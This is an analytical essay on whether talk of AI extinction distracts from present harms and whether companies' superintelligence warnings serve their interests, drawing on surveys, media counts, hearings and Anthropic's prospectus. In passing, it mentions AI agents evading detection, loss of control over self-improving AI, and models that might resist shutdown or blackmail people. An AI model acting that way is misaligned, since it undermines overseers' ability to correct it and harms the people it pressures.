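Company leaders now speak as if the third and fourth premises were nearly settled. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His opinion deserves attention because he knows what Meta's unreleased models can do, but outsiders cannot check it. Many companies have also shown that AI can help with research, but that is far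 from AI reliably producing one improvement after another with little human direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats that possibility as uncertain because AI systems still have trouble with long, complex tasks.

The last premise may remain unproven for as long as it matters, because only a catastrophe would test it conclusively. Researchers can still test parts of it, such as how well AI agents avoid detection, how much they help with biological weapons, and whether defenders using similar AI can stop them.

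## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of extinction scenarios argue mainly that talk of extinction reduces attention to, or action on, the harm AI already does. Whether they are right doesn't depend on whether the danger of extinction is real. Experiments have largely settled the immediate effect on news readers, finding that extinction stories do little or nothing to reduce their concern about present harms. Counts of news articles give partial evidence about the effect on media coverage. There is no good measurement of the effect on governments and funders, whose choices matter most.

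### The claim at its strongest

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A month earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk, leaving other people out.

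Price replied to the editors that even a small risk of extinction deserves attention, but present harms could still get less attention as a result.

Other critics made similar objections around the same time. Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. The worry is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites them for the concern that misguided fears could send resources in unproductive directions.

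The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is strongest when it accuses nobody of bad faith. Legislators have limited time, newspapers limited space and foundations limited money, and extinction makes a gripping story. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that the stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make it "a very easy thing to talk about", which does not mean that the greatest risk lies there. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a committee chair who keeps seeing extinction on the front page may well schedule a hearing on it. The people whose problems don't get a hearing as a result are often those with little influence, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program.

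Talk of extinction can distract from present harms even if attention to those harms has grown. If a foundation doubles its grants for work on biased AI but would have tripled them without the talk of extinction, that talk has still diverted money from the work. The claim of distraction is equally hard to prove and to refute because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### The argument in premises

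Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk, reconstruct the claim as an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
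- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on AI that may exist in the future.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from today's real harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives have also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing down risks. AI companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable",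 and Google withdrew the feature for further testing.

On the second premise, they argue that attention to one danger can draw attention to others, because a person who starts thinking about what could go wrong with AI is likely to notice several problems. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias may put effort into cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that ineffective.

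Their reply is good against the argument as they have written it, but a critic can drop most of the first premise. The critic's argument requires only that extinction talk uses up time and money that people would have spent on present harms, whether or not it also increases investment or helps executives.

Swoboda and colleagues cite growing interest in AI ethics as evidence that talk of extinction has not displaced that interest. But if ChatGPT made people more interested in everything about AI, the critics could still be right, because interest in present harms could have grown less than it would have without talk of extinction.

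### Ten hearing days

To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose a legislature has ten days for hearings on AI and would spend all of them on present harms if nobody mentioned extinction. The table compares four things that might happen when people begin to discuss extinction.

| What happens to the total | Days on extinction | Days on present harms | Days on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction | Effect on present harms |
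|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at ten | 3 | 7 | 10 | Three days lost |
| Interest in extinction raises it to 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Interest in extinction raises it to 18 | 5 | 13 | 10 | Three days gained |
| It rises to 15, but a popular new chatbot would have raised it to 15 anyway | 5 | 10 | 15 | Five days lost |

Talk of extinction increases the time legislators spend on present harms only if it adds more days of AI hearings than it uses. People who call it a distraction usually assume that the total number of days is fixed or nearly fixed, while their opponents assume that it grows. Either side may be right about a particular legislature, since a committee with a crowded calendar has less room to add hearings than a newly created one.

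A record of the hearings would not be enough to show whether talk of extinction took time from present harms. If the total rose from ten days to 15, with ten spent on present harms and five on extinction, present harms lost nothing if fear of extinction prompted the increase, but they lost five days if a chatbot prompted it and they would otherwise have had all 15. The share of time can also mislead, because in the first case it falls from all of the hearings to two-thirds even though present harms still get ten days.

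In the example, each hearing is about one subject or the other, but a hearing on whether companies must report serious incidents could help both a bank that lost money to AI-assisted fraud and an official who worries about losing control of AI. The two sides have less need to compete when more measures serve both purposes.

### What individuals worry about

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

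Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across subjects.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In May they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

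| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
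| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few differences will look significant by chance, and the adjusted P values correct for this.

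The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not make them think it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In February, the headlines made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm too. In the June experiment, whichever headlines they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

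One result fits the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June, in a larger experiment in which each person rated more statements. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so an effect as large as the one in May is unlikely among Americans. No Britons took part in June, so British readers may have responded differently.

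The experiments are good evidence that extinction stories do not quickly displace people's other worries. They cannot show what years of such stories do, because each participant read one set of headlines and answered immediately. The control group had also just lived through 2023, when extinction was often in the news, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more coverage on people who had already seen a lot of it.

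The rating scales let participants give high ratings to both kinds of harm, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present problems.

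At least one prominent critic has abandoned the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When the paper appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of much of the hype about AI, wrote that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he thought safety and ethics campaigners had often helped each other's causes despite being reluctant to work together.

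Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a longer exposure. They surveyed people before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The evening consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and 13 minutes of audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

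Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 40 to 60 percent. Afterwards it was 60 to 80 percent. However, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by only about 6 percentage points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

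The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and already gave far higher estimates than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no control group, the speaker is one of its two authors, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him.

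Kestin and Soares's study did not ask about present harms, which is its main limitation as evidence for the distraction claim. It provides some evidence that an hour of argument can make people more worried about extinction, but the distraction claim also requires evidence that they became less worried about something else, or did less about it. The study did ask people whether they agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction that researchers and executives had signed. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, but a person can agree that the danger should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above biased hiring or fraud.

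### What the media cover

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues blame the press for part of the problem, writing that much of the English-language coverage in 2023 amplified stories of catastrophe. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses.

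A large study of news articles shows that, over a longer period, extinction was far from the main subject. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets from January 2022 to October 2024. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative impact of AI. They then sorted the impacts into categories, and an article could belong to more than one.

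| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Violations of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images without consent, abusive messages | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, use of water | 1.9% |

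Newspaper articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risks by seven to one. Europe and the Middle East had the most coverage of existential risks, at 9 percent of articles.

The count is less useful for showing whether extinction displaced other subjects. It treats a front-page story and a short item on an inside page alike, and combines nearly three years into one figure, so it could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction dominated. Paywalls and broken links also prevented Allaham and colleagues from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected. In a sample of 1,060 impacts, GPT-4o put 14.6 percent in a clearly wrong category.

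As with the hearing calendar, even a perfect count wouldn't show whether extinction stories reduced coverage of AI's other harms. If they took up 7 percent of a fixed amount of space, the articles they displaced may have been about AI and jobs or about an unrelated subject. If they drew readers to the subject of AI, editors may have commissioned more articles about its other harms.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles and environmental risks in 0.7 percent, while the figures for left-leaning outlets were 6.8 and 2.4 percent. This difference is more likely to come from outlets choosing subjects that suit their politics than from talk of extinction displacing coverage of environmental harm. An editor who has little interest in carbon emissions from cars or power stations probably won't be very interested in emissions from AI either.

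### Where institutions put money, expertise and time

The most serious version of the claim concerns institutions, because they can act on present harms and individuals mostly cannot. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the Zurich experiments count against distraction in individuals. They consider it an open question how talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

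Grunewald made an early attempt to answer this question in 2023 by looking at policy, funding and public interest after that spring's warnings about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues report that he found Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or stayed level, and that organisations working on those harms were still receiving money. For example, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled.

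This was useful evidence against the prediction that groups working on present harms would soon run out of money, but it is weak evidence about later years. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the grants of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings. It is also impossible to tell from a larger grant how large it would have been if everyone had ignored extinction.

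*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes a leading argument that AI poses an existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on that risk. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The larger sum is evidence of distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research or kept the money.

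Talk of extinction may be more likely to divert expertise from present harms. A government has few engineers who can test an advanced model, and an engineer who spends a month checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon cannot spend that month checking whether it rejects older job applicants. A regulator could compare how its staff spent their time before and after it took on extinction risks. No such comparison seems to exist, and one would have to account for engineers who joined because they were worried about extinction and would not have joined to work on hiring software.

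For legislative time, Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the oversight of AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, most of them from the technology industry. Leach grouped their statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up:

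- AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for diseases.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building it in line with American values, and strict regulation would be un-American.

The prospect of extinction is not on the list. Leach thinks the promise of benefits drew attention away from present harms, because it made every harm seem worth accepting. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but that he hoped they would one day. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

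Her findings suggest a different cause for the neglect that critics blame on extinction talk. They also suggest that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms may face the same obstacle. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but he did not expect anyone to pause its development, because companies were in a "gold rush". A senator who believes that nobody can slow AI down has a reason to give up on both problems.

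This is evidence about how people in one subcommittee talked. Leach did not compare the hearings with earlier ones or measure how many bills on present harms the senators would otherwise have written. The titles do show that the subcommittee held hearings on present harms, since one was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse. The committee behind the warning still thought that catastrophic risks were possible, though less likely. This suggests that at least some legislators can consider the risk of extinction without neglecting present harms.

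### The argument about visibility

Hearing days and grants are fairly easy to count once somebody has defined the subject, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are more concerned with that definition. They argue that the organisers of important meetings on AI have defined "safety" so narrowly that many well-documented harms hardly appear.

Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of rich democracies discussed rules for AI. They say technical questions and speculation about global catastrophe dominated both. To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers and found 14 kinds of risk and harm to individuals, societies and the environment. These include discrimination, false information, exploitation of workers and use of natural resources.

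How people define a risk affects which experts they invite and what evidence they ask for. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Campaigners may see a violation of rights, while the company may see mainly a danger to its reputation. If only the company defines the problem, it may look for a solution in public relations. The communities that AI harms most are also underrepresented in decisions about it, so there may be nobody present to point out what an agenda omits.

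The programme of the British summit gives this argument some support. Of its four discussions about risks, three related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as a climate summit gives priority to global warming over local air pollution. The British government similarly said that existing international processes and national governments could deal with the other harms.

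The reply is reasonable for a harm that a city or national government can forbid, such as the city's use of biased software. It is less convincing for harms that cross borders. A company may pay people in one country to label disturbing pictures for a model it sells in another, and neither government can easily protect these workers alone. If a summit leaves them out because their problem is not a catastrophe, the argument about visibility is a good one.

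The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues establishes that researchers had documented many harms, but the claim that talk of extinction drew attention away from them needs further evidence. Diplomats had ignored data workers before they worried about extinction, and might have continued to do so without that worry. One could test the claim by comparing the agendas and final statements of similar meetings before and after 2023 to see whether particular harms were dropped when catastrophic risks were added.

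*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual list of immediate harms, like the focus on extinction, fails to describe the dangers to poorer countries. It points to Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models. An agenda that replaced extinction with the harms best known in London and Washington could still leave out many people in poorer countries.

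Stories can also limit the remedies people consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They argue that people who fear extinction call for centralised control, people who want faster progress reject regulation, and some people who study present harms think AI is too unjust for reform to help. If they are right, a legislature could spend plenty of time on present harms and still overlook modest, practical rules.

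That is plausible, but a single text from each group cannot show how much these ideas influence legislators. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that research on present harms helped inform the European Union's AI Act, which they see as concentrating on those harms rather than on speculative ones. The Act counts somewhat against the view that talk of extinction has taken over AI policy, although it also includes duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

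### Laws on present harms as a test

Talk of extinction has not crowded present harms out of politics entirely, since legislatures that heard a lot of it still passed several laws on other matters. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks from the biggest models, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller ones.

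The 2026 laws are a harder test of the claim, because superintelligence was by then an ordinary subject of political debate. That year the European Union still adopted a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, and California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide whether to fire someone. Both laws deal with harms that critics of extinction scenarios have long wanted legislators to address. They are strong evidence that politicians who have heard about extinction can still pay attention to other harms.

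New laws against AI's present harms are weak evidence against the more careful claim that talk of extinction delays or weakens such laws. Without that talk, legislators might have passed the same laws two years earlier, or passed stricter ones. They might also have acted later, if fear of powerful AI made them more willing to regulate AI in general. A list of new bans also leaves out protections that legislators weakened or postponed in the same period. To blame extinction talk for such a setback, a critic would have to rule out other causes, such as industry lobbying.

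California is probably the best place to look for an effect, because the same legislators worked on both subjects. The debate over SB 1047 in 2024 left legislators and their staff less time for other bills, but they still sent Newsom the bills on deepfakes. A researcher could examine which other AI bills failed that year, and whether the cause was a lack of committee time, opposition from companies or a lack of votes. Only a lack of committee time would suggest that talk of extinction had displaced other work.

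Talk of extinction may also be especially unlikely to displace work on intimate deepfakes and automated firing, because legislators can invite victims to testify and hardly anyone defends these practices in public. Attention to harms without an obvious victim, such as data centres' water use or a small bias spread across millions of decisions, depends much more on somebody investigating them. If talk of extinction does displace work on present harms, it is more likely to affect work on these less visible harms than the laws that make headlines.

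## Whether superintelligence warnings serve the companies that make them

Critics who call extinction talk a distraction often add that AI companies profit from it. This complaint usually combines three charges. The advertising charge is that warnings make AI look powerful, which helps sell it. The regulatory-capture charge is that warnings help companies get the rules they want. The inevitability charge is that warnings make superintelligence seem certain to arrive, so people argue about how to build it instead of whether to. The evidence is strongest that companies want to shape their own regulation, and weakest that fear of extinction helps sell AI. A warning can be true even if it helps the company that makes it.

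### Warnings as advertising

The charge that these warnings are advertising has three premises: warnings convince people that a company's AI is extremely capable, people who believe this are more likely to buy the product or invest in the company, and the company issues the warnings for that reason. The first two would show only that warnings happen to benefit the company, so anyone who accuses it of cynicism also needs the third.

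Albert Burneko, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), attributes engineers' predictions of doom partly to "cynical marketing reasons" and partly to the pleasure of thinking that their work decides humanity's fate. He jokes that blogs have a 2 percent chance of bringing the planets into alignment within a decade, so readers had better pay for blogs with sufficient guardrails. A columnist for ITWeb similarly complains that AI companies first asked for money because AI would cure every disease, and now also ask for it because AI is dangerous.

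Anthropic sells itself as the careful company. The combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point, according to an AP report in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a bank might choose Anthropic's model Claude because the company seems cautious, not because the model might kill everyone.

The accusation that warnings are advertising is also more plausible for some warnings than for others. When a company warns that its model can find security flaws that experts have missed, customers learn that the model can do difficult and valuable work. The accusation is much less plausible when the warning is that the model may resist being switched off, since that gives customers reason to think it may be unreliable.

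In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it to produce convincing fake text. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November. The episode brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but that doesn't establish why it delayed the release.

Fear of AI can also hurt these companies' business. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models, and 73 percent said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood. Anthropic planned to tell investors that public hostility to AI was a key risk, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo summarises.

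Internal messages in which marketing staff asked for more frightening warnings would confirm the charge that the warnings serve the companies. An experiment could also help by having investors or customers read the same product description with and without a warning about extinction. Critics have produced neither, so they have to rely on what companies do in public.

### What Anthropic told its investors

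Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether these warnings serve the companies that make them. In its 26 October prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledged that people held this concern even "within our organization". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic mentioned models that might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people, and a catastrophe that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

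Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages, or 28 percent, to risks of all kinds. SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages, or 14 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion at that price, so they have a large financial interest in how the public sees AI.

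Anthropic's share sale is poor evidence that its warnings attracted investors. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That growth was an excellent reason to buy, even for investors who hadn't read the risk section. SpaceX had also raised $75 billion while listing far fewer dangers, although it sells rocket launches as well as AI.

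Companies that sell shares in the United States must also disclose serious risks, and many list a large number. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If he had left that danger out of the prospectus, shareholders could have accused him of hiding it. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talk of existential risk used to be an easy way for Anthropic to distinguish itself from OpenAI, but that a prospectus attaches legal liability to what managers say they believe.

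The wording of Anthropic's warning is more informative than the fact that the company gave one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems with the goals of AI systems as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic's leaders thought that talk of extinction attracted money, they would have had strong reason to emphasise it to potential investors. This counts against the charge that such warnings are advertising, though not conclusively, because lawyers tend to make any prospectus duller.

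Warnings can become evidence against the company that gives them. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Years of public warnings make it easier to argue that the developers knew about the danger.

### Rules that suit the companies

Critics charge that superintelligence warnings lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it should control. They argue that the warnings persuade legislators that AI needs special rules, and that legislators then turn to the companies for advice because they know the technology best. On this view, the companies use that influence to burden smaller rivals or to avoid outside control.

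Regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for a safety audit, the audit would cost about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue for nine months, but 10 percent of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

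The companies' behaviour over SB 1047 doesn't fit a common plan to hold back smaller rivals. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Some start-ups also opposed it, because they build on larger companies' models and feared losing access. If the largest companies had mainly wanted safety rules to hinder competitors, more of them should have supported the bill.

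There is better evidence that companies want to police themselves. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argues in *Slippery slop* that Amodei has "transfixed Washington with apocalyptic warnings" to propose self-regulation. She is particularly critical of his request for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Companies may need such an exemption to slow down together, but it could also let the biggest of them jointly decide how fast everyone moves.

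Khan compares this with Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018. She thinks Meta designed them to prevent government scrutiny. Almost a decade later, evidence at jury trials showed that Meta had concealed serious harm to children and teenagers. This history is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, whether or not the danger that prompts them is real.

In the summer of 2026, however, Amodei went beyond self-regulation and called for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on agencies such as the one that oversees aviation. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik answers in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that the companies accept regulation as long as they have designed it. He quotes Altman's preference for a "lighter touch" and his view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits.

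In October, Anthropic took a draft federal bill to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico description quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke" and remarkably self-serving.

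He is right that a company drafting a threshold can choose one it expects to stay below. The word "imminent" could also exclude a model that makes a later loss of control more likely without doing immediate damage. But the bill would let the government block Anthropic's own products, which self-regulation would not. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe above all might well propose a similar bill. The draft fits both explanations, so the amendments Anthropic accepts or resists will be better evidence of its motives.

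The companies have access to power. Late in September, the heads of the largest AI companies had a private lunch at the White House. Trump then sat among them and promised "tremendous self-regulation", according to Khan. It is less clear that warnings earned them the invitation. These are some of the most valuable companies in the world, and presidents met the heads of such companies long before anyone worried about superintelligence. When Trump ordered officials after the lunch to call AI "Super Intelligence", he spoke of its "limitless opportunities", which suggests that the promise of AI impressed him more than the danger.

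City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* openly defends self-regulation as the best prospect for sensible rules, arguing that nobody in government understands the technology well enough to write them. The article quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies adopt voluntary governance partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". That is close to Khan's accusation, but City Journal regards it as an advantage.

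The defenders' best example is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of its advisory board credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable. He also says that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise impose something worse, and he doubts that Washington can still make that threat credibly. His example therefore supports inspection by industry experts alongside a strong regulator, but gives little support to replacing the regulator. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, also considers self-regulation insufficient (*Why AI safety requires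 more than industry self-regulation*, 2026).

Khan wants mandatory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies. A company could sincerely fear human extinction and still oppose a break-up. But if it warned of extinction and then fought mandatory testing by outsiders, the accusation of regulatory capture would be hard to dismiss.

### From "should we?" to "how should we?"

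Burneko's main complaint in Defector is that warnings encourage fatalism. He wrote in September 2026, after two Anthropic employees said on Twitter that AI could kill everyone. One of them put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Burneko noticed that neither was pleading with humanity to stop. One had resigned, but most people who make such predictions continue to build AI. Burneko concludes that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and so to ask "How should we?" instead of "Should we?"

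Burneko thinks Roko's basilisk works by the same trick. People treat one imagined future as fixed, react to it before it arrives, and forget that they could choose a different one. This describes the popular basilisk well, since in that version people build a machine because they fear it. He also allows that the engineers may believe what they say, so his argument does not depend on anyone lying.

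The ITWeb columnist calls this "the commercial value of inevitability". If nothing can stop AI, countries and companies must race to adopt it, and anyone who asks about cost or accountability seems to be resisting progress. He compares this to the fear before 2000 that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Talk of an apocalypse made the fault seem beyond human control, although engineers could find and repair it.

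The inevitability charge depends on two claims, that insiders call AI unstoppable and that other people believe them, and there is some evidence for both. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a claim that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Leach found that senators had adopted the industry's idea that nobody can stop AI's development.

Taken alone, though, a warning of extinction is a reason not to build AI. The sense that AI is inevitable comes from a separate claim, that somebody else will build it anyway, and people can make that claim without mentioning any danger. Leach's witnesses mostly made it while promising cures for diseases. Critics would do better to challenge that claim directly, since governments have restricted other profitable and dangerous technologies.

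Burneko also wrote that insiders overwhelmingly do not want AI's development halted or slowed. Three days later, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His essay contradicts Burneko's claim for at least one prominent insider, but it partly supports Burneko's larger point, because a slower route to superintelligence is still an answer to the question of how to build it.

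The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence" and said he had never wanted to ban innovation, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Sanders and Casar, who heard the same warnings, proposed a ban. Partly because of the warnings, the question of whether to build superintelligence was more prominent at the end of 2026 than it had been for years. A survey could measure the effect properly by showing an executive's warning to some people but not others, then asking them all whether governments can stop AI.

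### Whether the companies mean it

AI companies can exploit stories about superintelligence, but the stories are older than the companies and weren't invented to sell their products. Good wrote about the ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s, and Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer in 2003, seven years before DeepMind was founded.

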